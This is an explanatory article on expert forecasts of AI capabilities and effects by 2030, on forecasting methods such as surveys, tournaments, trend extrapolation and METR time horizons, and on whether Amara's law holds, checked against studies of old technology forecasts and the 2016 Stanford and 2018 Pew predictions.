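# Expert forecasts of AI in 2030, and whether technology is overestimated in the short run and underestimated in the long run

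## What a forecast of AI in 2030 is, and where AI stands in December 2026

A forecast of artificial intelligence (AI) in 2030 is a statement about what AI models will be able to do by then, how widely people will use them, or what they will change. Since 2016, several research groups have collected forecasts from AI researchers, economists and experienced forecasters. Others have made their own by extending measured trends or writing year-by-year scenarios. Much of the debate is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work. Some forecasters expect AGI before the end of 2030, while others expect great advances by then but no AGI.

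The earliest of these forecasts looked fourteen years ahead to 2030, and many of the shorter-term predictions made with them have already come true or failed. They also provide evidence about Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run.

### Four ways to make a forecast

The most direct way to forecast AI is to survey the people who build it. Organisers put the same questions to hundreds or thousands of AI researchers and publish the range of answers. A survey can show what researchers believe and, if repeated, how their views change, but not whether they are right. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, and that a change of wording has moved experts'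 answers by decades. Language models largely drafted the review, and the researchers checked it.

Participants in a forecasting tournament give probabilities for questions with a deadline and fixed rules. They often read one another's reasons and revise their answers, and the organisers later score the answers against what happened. Tournaments can show who forecasts well over a year or two, but not that the same people will do well over fifteen years or on an event without precedent. Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, works in much the same way all year round.

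Trend extrapolation starts from a measurement instead of an opinion. The forecaster takes a quantity with a known history, such as the amount of computation used to train the largest models, and extends its trend into the future. This can show where the current trend leads, but it can't predict a breakthrough or a stall. The quantity measured may also be only loosely related to what people care about.

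In a scenario, the writers describe one course of events in order and explain its causes. This can show how developments might contribute to one another, and a sceptical reader can point to the step that looks wrong. It does not show how likely that course is. Each added detail makes the whole story less probable, even though it also makes it easier to picture.

Sarma and colleagues report that predicted dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, on forecasting sites and in models based on computing power, and they treat this agreement as added evidence. The methods are probably not independent enough to support that reasoning, because researchers who answer surveys have seen the same trend charts as everyone else, and scenario writers build on those charts too.

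### Medians, probabilities and resolution

Suppose ten people each name the year in which AI will first do the whole job of a software engineer as well as a person does. They answer 2027, 2028, 2028, 2029, 2030, 2046, 2050, 2055, 2060 and 2080. The median, or middle answer, is 2038, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. This means only that half the group gave an earlier year and half gave a later one. Nobody named a year within seven years of 2038. Five people think the event is close and five think it is about twenty years off or more, so reporting that experts expect it in 2038 would misrepresent all ten. If the person who said 2030 switched to 2045, the median would rise by more than seven years.

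Forecasters still use medians, because a single extreme answer can greatly change an average. If the last person had said 2500 instead of 2080, the average would have moved from 2043 to 2085, while the median would have stayed the same. Reporting the spread as well shows readers that the group disagrees. Here the middle six answers run from 2028 to 2055.

Experts on real panels can disagree nearly as sharply. In 2025 the organisers of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of specialists, asked how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar reward, and AI solved one in September 2026. Sarma and colleagues report that one quarter of the experts gave a probability of 81% and another quarter gave only 30%.

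The 30% forecast was not necessarily wrong just because the event happened, since events that a forecaster rates at 30% should happen about three times in ten. It therefore takes many answers to tell whether a forecaster's probabilities are reliable. A common way to score each answer is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. On the Millennium question, 81% scores (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 0.04 and 30% scores (1 − 0.30)² = 0.49. A person who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

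Before organisers can score a forecast, they have to resolve it by comparing the question with events under rules they fixed beforehand. Writing such a rule is fairly easy for a mathematical proof but not for the arrival of AGI, so forecasting sites use a list of concrete tests instead. Sarma and colleagues think this probably makes the sites' dates for AGI earlier than those in surveys, because a narrower definition is easier to meet.

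A forecast's lead time is the time between the day it is made and the date it is about. A forecast about the end of 2030 had a lead time of fourteen years in 2016 and has one of four years now. Forecasts with long lead times have a poor reputation in this field. An older analysis that Sarma and colleagues cite, based on a limited set of predictions, found that forecasters tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction. Recent Metaculus forecasts have not followed this pattern. The median forecast for AGI there, under the site's rather easy definition, was about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026, so the expected wait fell from fifty years to seven in only six years.

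### What AI can do, how widely people use it, and what it changes

A new ability first exists in one model, usually inside the company that trained it. Businesses and private users may then adopt it, and changes in productivity, employment or daily habits come later, if at all. A forecast can be about the ability, its adoption or its effects, which can move at very different speeds. Sarma and colleagues give the example of American factories, where productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first use of electric power. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had 100 million users within two months of its launch. But fast adoption does not guarantee a fast effect on the economy, because firms still have to reorganise their work around the new tool, as the factories did.

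A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no large effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right. The distinction also matters to anyone acting on a forecast. A government that fears AI-assisted cyberattacks has to worry as soon as one model can carry them out, while a government that fears unemployment can watch the labour market.

Two people who both define AGI by ability could agree on every fact about the AI of 2030 and still disagree about whether AGI had arrived, because they may set the bar at different levels. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined AGI in 2025 as AI with the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapted psychological tests to score models in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and perception. On their scale, where 100% meets the definition, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5 scored 57%. The forecaster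 Ryan Greenblatt uses a much higher bar, "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which has to equal or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task, including learning new skills.

### Benchmarks and time horizons

Most statements about what AI can do now rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks on which researchers score AI models. Benchmarks let researchers compare models and extrapolate from past scores, but they become less useful as scores near the top. On MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, scores rose from about 44% in 2020 to over 86% in 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach, and after that the test could measure little further progress. Researchers then wrote a much harder set of questions, Humanity's Last Exam. OpenAI's o1 model got about 8% of it right, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Claude Fable 5.2* that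 its newest model scored 74% with tools allowed. Scores can also overstate a model's ability, because test questions leak into training data and developers tune their models to the benchmarks in use.

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, devised a measure without a ceiling of 100%. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the procedure. Paid professionals first attempt the tasks, which come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results that gives the probability of success p for a task of human length t, roughly

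p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the curve passes through 0.8.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster. Its chance of success is about even across such tasks as a group, but varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a competent newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knows the code might need far less time.

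The growth has been steep. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026. The last row below comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on The Information's reporting on METR's 20 November update.

| Model | Released | Human working time of the tasks it can complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the first ChatGPT) | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
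| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours (METR's first estimate was 2 hours 17 minutes) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a working week |

The longer estimates are much less certain than the shorter ones. For Claude Opus 4.6, the range of plausible values ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. The November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still warn in METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult.

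The length of task that AI can complete also depends a good deal on the required success rate. In the month that Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour. Part of the gap between half an hour and twelve hours exists because the longer figure requires success only half the time.

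Small differences in the growth rate matter even more over four years. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months. Faisal puts the recent pace at one doubling every 3.6 months. Starting from a 40-hour week, the slower rate would bring the horizon to about two and a half working years by the end of 2030. The faster rate would bring it to about 250 working years, and it is no longer clear what the measure would mean at that length.

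### What AI could do by early December 2026

The most striking results are in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on 20 November. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, 2026). Mathematicians and companies have solved hundreds of long-standing open problems with AI since the start of September, including these two.

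In software, the strongest models often complete self-contained tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They succeed less often on the jobs that come up inside a working AI laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the OpenAI staff's research tasks that need two to four hours of human work, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that need four to eight hours, up from 13%. Success rates also differed greatly by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, but the lower success rates fit METR's finding that agents do worse on messier work.

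The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work, measuring how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at its high-effort setting, about twice the score of any other model in its comparison. That is about sixteen times the October 2025 score, but more than half of the projects still fell below a professional's standard.

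Models' judgment is weaker than this suggests. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train them with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets a reward for success. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, whose merits may take years to appear. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* therefore leaves open whether the skill behind the Riemann proof will carry over to ordinary work, or whether models will keep solving the hardest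 problems in mathematics while struggling with tasks such as planning a wedding. Forecasters' disagreement over whether AGI will arrive by 2030 is largely about this question.

Four years remain until the end of 2030. OpenAI released ChatGPT about four years ago, when the time horizon was 30 seconds.

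## The claim about the short run and the long run

If Amara's law holds for AI, forecasts for the next few years should turn out too high, and forecasts for several decades ahead too low. Most support for the law comes from anecdotes, such as the crash of internet companies around 2000 and the internet's later success. Researchers who checked large collections of old forecasts found that long-range forecasts overestimated progress at least as often as they underestimated it, with computing as the main exception.

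### Where the saying comes from

The psychologist and computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider gave a version of the claim in *Libraries of the Future* (1965): people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. He called this "a modern maxim", so he was presumably not the first to say it. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* presents Licklider's sentence alongside the familiar one about the effects of technology, which it credits to Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation. It dates Amara's sentence to 1978 without naming a document.

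There is very little record of Amara's own words. Matt Ridley, in his *Times* column *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, could not establish when or in what context Amara made the claim. Ridley asked Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo thought it probably first appeared in a report from the 1960s or 1970s, but could not name a publication. He remembered writing the idea down in his own research journals in the mid-1980s. Saffo said that Amara thought of it as an observation and was uncomfortable when others named it after him, and that vaguer forms of the idea go back to the early 1900s.

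Later versions changed both the numbers and the subject. The quotation site WIST (2023) traces Bill Gates's version to the afterword of the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, where the short run is two years and the long run ten. A self-help version, about what a person can achieve in one year and in ten, also circulates under Gates's name. Farnam Street's *Gates’ Law* lists Tony Robbins, Peter Drucker and Arthur C. Clarke among the others credited with it. The attribution to Clarke is odd, because he wrote in 1951 that in the long run, and often in the short run too, "the most daring prophecies seem laughably conservative" (reproduced in *Arthur C. Clarke and future technology*, 2024).

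Ridley reasons that between the early disappointment and the later surprise there must be a moment when expectations are about right, and he puts it at fifteen years. In his view, people expect too much of an innovation over the first ten years and too little over the first twenty. These figures are a guess, and one of his examples fits them badly. William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer* imagined a worldwide computer network with profound effects, and Ridley says this vision looked overrated fifteen years later, when by his figures it should have looked about right.

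### Why people might make both errors

The simplest explanation for overestimating technology in the short run is excitement. When scientists announced the first draft of the human genome in 2000, Bill Clinton said it was conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation of stars. Ten years later genomics had produced little of medical use, and critics called it hype. Ridley counts this as an example of Amara's law. But Clinton's prediction was about grandchildren, so ten years was too soon to call it wrong.

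People also forget how slowly organisations take up new tools. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law*, a column on the economics of the saying, gives this as the main cause of the short-run error. A new product has to get past purchasing rules, compatibility checks, training and staff who like their existing routines, and the engineers who designed it rarely foresee these obstacles. VideaHealth, whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays, learned that dentists especially liked its coloured overlays because they could show them to patients who were reluctant to have a filling. Nobody could have predicted this from the algorithm's accuracy.

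The same column attributes the long-run error to the number of people experimenting at once. Thousands of firms try things, copy what works and build on one another's products, and no forecaster can predict the combined result. Digital music is its best example. MP3 compression made songs easy to send over a network, and the file-sharing service Napster showed that people wanted to get music this way, but there were no suitable licences or ways to pay. Someone watching the lawsuits and falling revenues might reasonably have concluded that the technology's importance had been exaggerated. But over the next two decades, streaming subscriptions changed how companies produce, distribute and charge for music.

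Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave a third, mathematical explanation in 1963. He wrote that people extend the past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially, so their predictions are usually too conservative. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in a study of past AI forecasts, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Shannon added that forecasters who work from past trends predict faster trains but fail to foresee the aeroplane.

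The short-run half of the claim resembles the planning fallacy, a bias that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979. People underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. Outside observers tend to overestimate the time. The planning fallacy fits Licklider's version, which is about what people can get done, better than it fits Amara's.

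### A worked example

Suppose people expect the effect of a new technology to grow by 10 units a year, reaching 10t after t years. The real effect starts at 2 units and doubles every two years, so after t years it is 2 × 2^(t/2). The last column shows the real effect if it doubled every year instead.

| Year | Expected effect | Real effect, doubling every two years | Real effect, doubling every year |
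|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| 5 | 50 | 11 | 64 |
| 8 | 80 | 32 | 512 |
| 11 | 110 | 91 | 4,096 |
| 12 | 120 | 128 | 8,192 |
| 16 | 160 | 512 | 131,072 |

With the slower doubling, expectations are too high from the first few months until year 11, when people expect 110 units and get about 91. The overestimate is largest around year 8, when an observer would see only 40% of the expected effect and might well give up on the technology, four years before it overtook the forecast. In year 12 people expect 120 units and get 128, and from then on their expectations are too low by a growing margin.

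The example depends on people's excitement as well as on compounding. The real effect initially grows at about 0.7 units a year, so people who expect 10 units a year are expecting about fourteen times the current pace. If they had projected the current pace in a straight line, their forecasts would have been too low from the first day, because a curve that bends upwards rises above a straight line that starts at the same slope. Shannon's argument therefore explains underestimates over any period, but not short-run overestimates.

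The long-run half of the claim also depends on growth continuing for long enough. If the effect followed the same curve but stopped for good at 100 units, a little after year 11, people who expected another 10 units every year would never underestimate it. Many technologies do level off, and a forecaster looking at the early part of the curve can't easily tell whether a given technology will.

### What would count against it

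The saying has no fixed boundary between the short run and the long run. In the example, expectation and reality cross between years 4 and 5 if the effect doubles every year, just before year 12 if it doubles every two years, and between years 28 and 29 if it doubles every four years. For them to cross at Ridley's fifteen years, the effect would have to double about every 29 months. Someone who chooses the boundary afterwards can fit the saying to almost any case in which expectation was first too high and later too low.

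It is also unclear when the short run begins. The economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that it would be clear by about 2005 that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. This seven-year forecast was much too low. Ridley nevertheless presents it as an example of Amara's law, because he counts from the birth of the technology and thinks Krugman wrote after the first excitement had faded. Counted from the date of the forecast, it is a short-run underestimate and therefore evidence against the law. Counting from the forecast date is more useful for judging forecasts, because a reader always knows the lead time but may not know where a technology is in its cycle of hype and disappointment.

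When time is measured this way, a forecast counts against the law if it is about the near future and proves too low, or about the distant future and proves too high. If F.H. Clauser was right, engineers have made many forecasts of the first kind. In a 1967 report for the National Academy of Sciences, which *Conservatives* quotes, Clauser wrote that old predictions of aircraft speed, engine power and radar range turned out too cautious whenever somebody checked them, because engineers saw the immediate problems so clearly that they expected progress to flatten out. Clauser gave no lead times in that passage, so some of these errors may belong to the long run, where they would support the law.

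The early history of AI includes many long-run overestimates. The best known is from Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, who wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser traces this prediction to 1960, though writers often date it to 1965. Either way, the deadline passed in the 1980s without such machines. The mathematician I.J. Good estimated in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. By 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in about 1994, give or take ten years.

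These men's optimism seems to have been common among their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected computers to reach the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, and another 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years. More than half therefore expected it by 2022. The first ChatGPT, released that year, fell far short of that level, so the fifty-year forecast was too optimistic.

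Famous quotations make the early field look more extreme than it was. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Shannon thought machines smarter than people were a long way off. In 1961 John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, listened to Minsky and his colleague John McCarthy argue for faster progress. He was not persuaded, and asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

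Later collections of AI predictions have their own bias. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in one widely used set came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and people Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Averages over such a set reflect what these groups believed and are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

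### Effects or capabilities

Amara's wording is about the effect of a technology, while Licklider's is about what people can do. The difference matters for AI because its effects can lag years behind its abilities. If the law covers only effects, forecasters can underestimate next year's models without contradicting it. Friction inside organisations, the best explanation for why people overestimate technology in the short run, also applies only to effects. It is no reason to expect researchers to take longer than they hope to get a model to prove a theorem.

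Simon's forecast shows how far technical capability and economic use can differ. He gave twenty years for what machines could do "technologically", but he expected people to keep their economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment, solving unfamiliar problems and serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser doubts for this reason that Simon meant anything like AGI. People were still doing those jobs in 1980, so the economic half of the forecast looks sensible even though the technical half failed badly. The example also runs against the usual story because Simon overestimated what machines would be able to do.

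Predictions of a technology's effects seem harder to get right than predictions of technical change. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened later. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions about effects did significantly worse than predictions of technical change. Experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. A test of Amara's law would need to separate effects that people exaggerated from effects that they missed, and Wise's abstract does not do this.

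### How old forecasts turned out

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a policy research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts independently rate these forecasts on a five-point scale, which ran from a remarkable prediction that had come true, through "Not Yet", to "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average was at least the second-best rating, and about 45% met that standard. Business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes were among the highest rated, while human hibernation and nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest.

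Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, though it is not obvious what they meant. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, inferred their meaning from a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener would have bet on those at even money, give or take a factor of five, which corresponds to probabilities between about 17% and 83%. The hundred "very likely" innovations should therefore have had probabilities above 83%. By that standard, Kahn and Wiener were far too confident about events up to 33 years away.

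Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. He thinks this was because computing already had steady trends in performance and cost in 1967, and those trends continued. The economist John Kay, discussing the Hudson Institute's work, similarly argues that someone who extended past trends from 1966 would have expected far too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. In most fields, then, progress looked more like the curve that levels off than the one that keeps doubling.

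A list like this can show overestimates much more easily than underestimates. Kahn and Wiener named things they thought would happen, so a failed item nearly always means they expected too much. An important invention they never thought of isn't on the list, so it doesn't count against them. Their 45% is good evidence of overconfidence over 33 years, but it can't show whether they also underestimated the total amount of change.

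Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, looked for errors in both directions. Open Philanthropy commissioned the study from the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology. Its analysts took 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, all with lead times of at least ten years, and could check 435 of them. The subjects included population, energy and the economy as well as technology. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the lead time on either side of the predicted date. For a ten-year forecast made in 1990, the event had to happen between 1997 and 2003.

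After removing twelve outliers, Mullins found these success rates:

| Lead time | Forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 16 | 34% |
| 11 to 20 years | 124 | 42 | 34% |
| More than 20 years | 252 | 94 | 37% |

The allowed error grew with the lead time, from three years either way for a ten-year forecast to nine for a thirty-year forecast, so the similar success rates of short and long forecasts do not mean that they were equally precise. Mullins put the success rate of random guesses at 21%. Forecasts based on measured trends succeeded 49% of the time, and those based on expert opinion 17%.

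Mullins found that events came early about as often as they came late. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study of some 300 forecasts by the same group, reached the same result and also found that forecasts with shorter lead times were more accurate. Taken at face value, the timing result counts against the second half of Amara's law, because if people regularly underestimated the long run, most events in Mullins's sample should have come earlier than forecast.

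An event's timing can be compared with a forecast only once the event has happened. Mullins's results include a known date for 236 of 423 forecasts. The other 187 were left out of the timing calculation, and many of them presumably predicted things that had still not happened. Including them would add to the share of overestimates, but it is hard to say by how much, because some of them concerned quantities or conditions rather than the arrival of something new.

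Mullins had 58 expert forecasts after removing outliers, almost all from a 1964 RAND study. Only 19 had come true, on average about six years sooner than the experts had predicted. That average leaves out the forecasts that had not come true, many of which were too optimistic. Even the six years may not mean much, because some of the RAND forecasts described things that already existed. One was that soldiers would have a light rocket weapon by 1984, which sounds like the bazooka of 1942.

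Long-range forecasts did better in a study of military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, checked forecasts that several authors made in the 1990s about 2020 and called their accuracy "respectably high". All these figures depend heavily on which forecasts the researchers chose and how generously they read them.

Muehlhauser, who had commissioned Mullins's study, concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was difficult to learn much from any of these exercises. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that a central data store would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991, but that could have happened in different decades depending on whether "wide" meant thousands of users or billions. Forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and hardly anyone recorded what simply extrapolating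 the trend would have predicted at the time. Muehlhauser was also unconvinced by Mullins's figure for random guessing.

A fair test of Amara's law would need the same people to forecast the same measurable quantity at a short and a long lead time, and to say how sure they were. Almost none of the older forecasts meet that standard. The AI forecasts of 2022 to 2026 come closer, because many have numbers and deadlines, but so far only the short-run ones can be checked.

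## How experts pictured 2030 in 2016 and 2018

Two groups of experts described the AI of 2030 well before ChatGPT existed. A Stanford University panel published its forecast in September 2016, and 979 people answered a question from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in the summer of 2018. Four years remain, so most of the predictions can't yet be judged right or wrong, but we can see which are ahead of schedule, on schedule or behind.

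### The Stanford panel

The earlier forecast is *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence. The study is a Stanford project to assess AI and its influence on society at regular intervals for a century. It began in December 2014 (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*). Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired its first panel, which had seventeen members. They were AI researchers from universities and companies, and scholars of economics, law and policy. Some members had a stake in the subject. Rodney Brooks had co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and Astro Teller ran X, the laboratory where Google's parent company was developing self-driving cars.

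The panel covered eight domains of life in a typical North American city: transport, home and service robots, health care, education, poor communities, public safety, work, and entertainment. It left out military uses. The members agreed on one text with few dates and no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for their forecast. Many of the predictions also depend on conditions, such as regulators approving medical software faster.

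The panel was boldest about driving. It wrote that autonomous transport would "soon be commonplace" and cited a forecast that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020. It expected cars to drive better than people, and city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work. It expected much less from robots. Special-purpose machines would deliver packages and clean offices, but the cost of reliable hardware would limit them to narrow jobs.

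In health care, the panel expected software to suggest diagnoses and give medical images a second check, but not fully automated radiology. Automated tutors, online courses and virtual reality would spread in education without replacing teachers. At work, AI would probably "replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term", although taxi and truck drivers were at risk. The panel thought it highly unlikely that AI would take over all human jobs within a generation. Stone summed up the forecast in the Harvard Gazette (2016) as "specialized AI applications" that would become more common and more useful.

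### The Pew and Elon canvassing

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) reports a survey in which Pew and Elon University asked people to choose between two pictures of 2030. In the first, AI would "enhance human capacities and empower them", and most people would be better off most of the time than in 2018. In the second, AI would "lessen human autonomy and agency" so much that most people would not be better off. The first picture got 63% of the answers and the second got 37%, while 25 people chose neither.

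The 63% is the share of respondents who found the better outcome more likely, not the probability they gave it. The question also tied well-being to autonomy, although a person could expect to gain one and lose the other. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, objected to this in a reply published in Elon University's *Survey X* (2018). He was confident that AI would enhance people's abilities and reduce their autonomy, and thought that whether they ended up better off was a separate question. The survey's question will be hard to settle even in 2030, because the organisers did not say how to measure whether people are better off.

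The main hopes, as Elon University lists them, were for more efficient work and daily life, better health care, and education adapted to each pupil. Anderson and colleagues group the fears under five headings:

- People lose control over their lives to automated decisions they do not understand.
- Companies and governments use personal data for profit or power.
- Job losses widen economic divisions and cause unrest.
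- Dependence on machines weakens people's ability to think and act for themselves.
- Autonomous weapons, cybercrime and propaganda cause great harm.

Some respondents thought the benefits would come first. Andrew McLaughlin, a former Google policy chief then at Yale, expected massive benefits in the short term, and harms that might take decades to recognise. Greg Shannon of Carnegie Mellon University thought the good effects would appear to outweigh the bad by four to one, but by only two to one in the long term.

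Pew called the exercise a canvassing because it was not a representative survey. According to Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2018), the organisers invited more than 10,000 people, many from lists compiled for earlier studies, and let them share the link. The number who took part was less than a tenth of the number invited. Of the 519 who described themselves, 33% were professors or teachers and 8% were technology developers or administrators. About 70% lived in North America.

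The people who reply to such an invitation may differ from those who ignore it. If Pew had invited 10,000 people, half of them optimists, and 12.6% of the optimists but only 7.4% of the others had replied, it would have received 630 hopeful answers and 370 unhopeful ones. That is the published split of 63% to 37%, even though the invited group was evenly divided. More replies would not have corrected this, because the same difference in reply rates would have produced the same split.

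For its surveys of the American public, Pew Research Center instead mails invitations to a random sample of addresses. According to SSRS, which conducts the interviews, this gives nearly every adult a chance of selection. The results are then weighted to match the population by age, education and similar traits. Experts are harder to sample because there is no complete list of them. When Pew surveyed 1,013 American AI experts in 2024, it drew up a list of authors and presenters at 21 conferences, which at least defined who counted as an expert.

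Press reports blurred these distinctions. Kelleher (2018), in *37% of Tech Experts Worry Artificial Intelligence Will Make Humanity Worse*, described the respondents as AI experts and said that over a third feared people would be worse off. Many respondents worked in other fields, and the answer Kelleher reported as "worse off" was "not better off", which includes people whose lives stay about the same. The canvassing and the Stanford forecast were not fully independent, because Stone and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson took part in both.

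### Driving

When the Stanford panel wrote, Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.5 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent. The prediction that cars would become better drivers than people has therefore come true early, at least in the five cities these figures cover.

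The forecast that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020 was much too early. In late 2026, paying customers can ride without a driver in 15 American metropolitan areas, and Waymo, which serves all of them, has about 4,000 cars, according to *Robotaxis in den USA* (2026). Most North American cities have no such service.

UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that Waymo's paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in early 2026. But according to *Robotaxis in den USA*, Waymo had announced the half-million figure by the end of March and has not announced a higher one since, despite adding five metropolitan areas. The panel had thought driverless cars might arrive suddenly enough to surprise the public, but Waymo has opened city by city.

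The predicted changes to city life are further behind. The panel wrote that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete, but also warned that empty cars might add to the total distance driven. So far, the warning looks more accurate. Waymo completed a record 1.53 million rides in California in September 2026. But in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found from the state regulator's data that Waymo's cars carry no passenger for nearly half of the miles they drive.

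In 2018, Barry Hughes of the University of Denver told the Pew Research Center that he expected self-driving vehicles by 2030 and that they would be liberating for his wife, whose sight was getting worse. Waymo began opening its driverless service to the public in Denver in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

### Household robots

The panel was cautious about robots, and that caution has held up well. It noted that hopes for new kinds of home robot after the Roomba had mostly gone unmet. Cheap, safe robot arms had recently reached hundreds of laboratories, and the panel guessed that the resulting research on handling objects might become useful in homes "around 2025".

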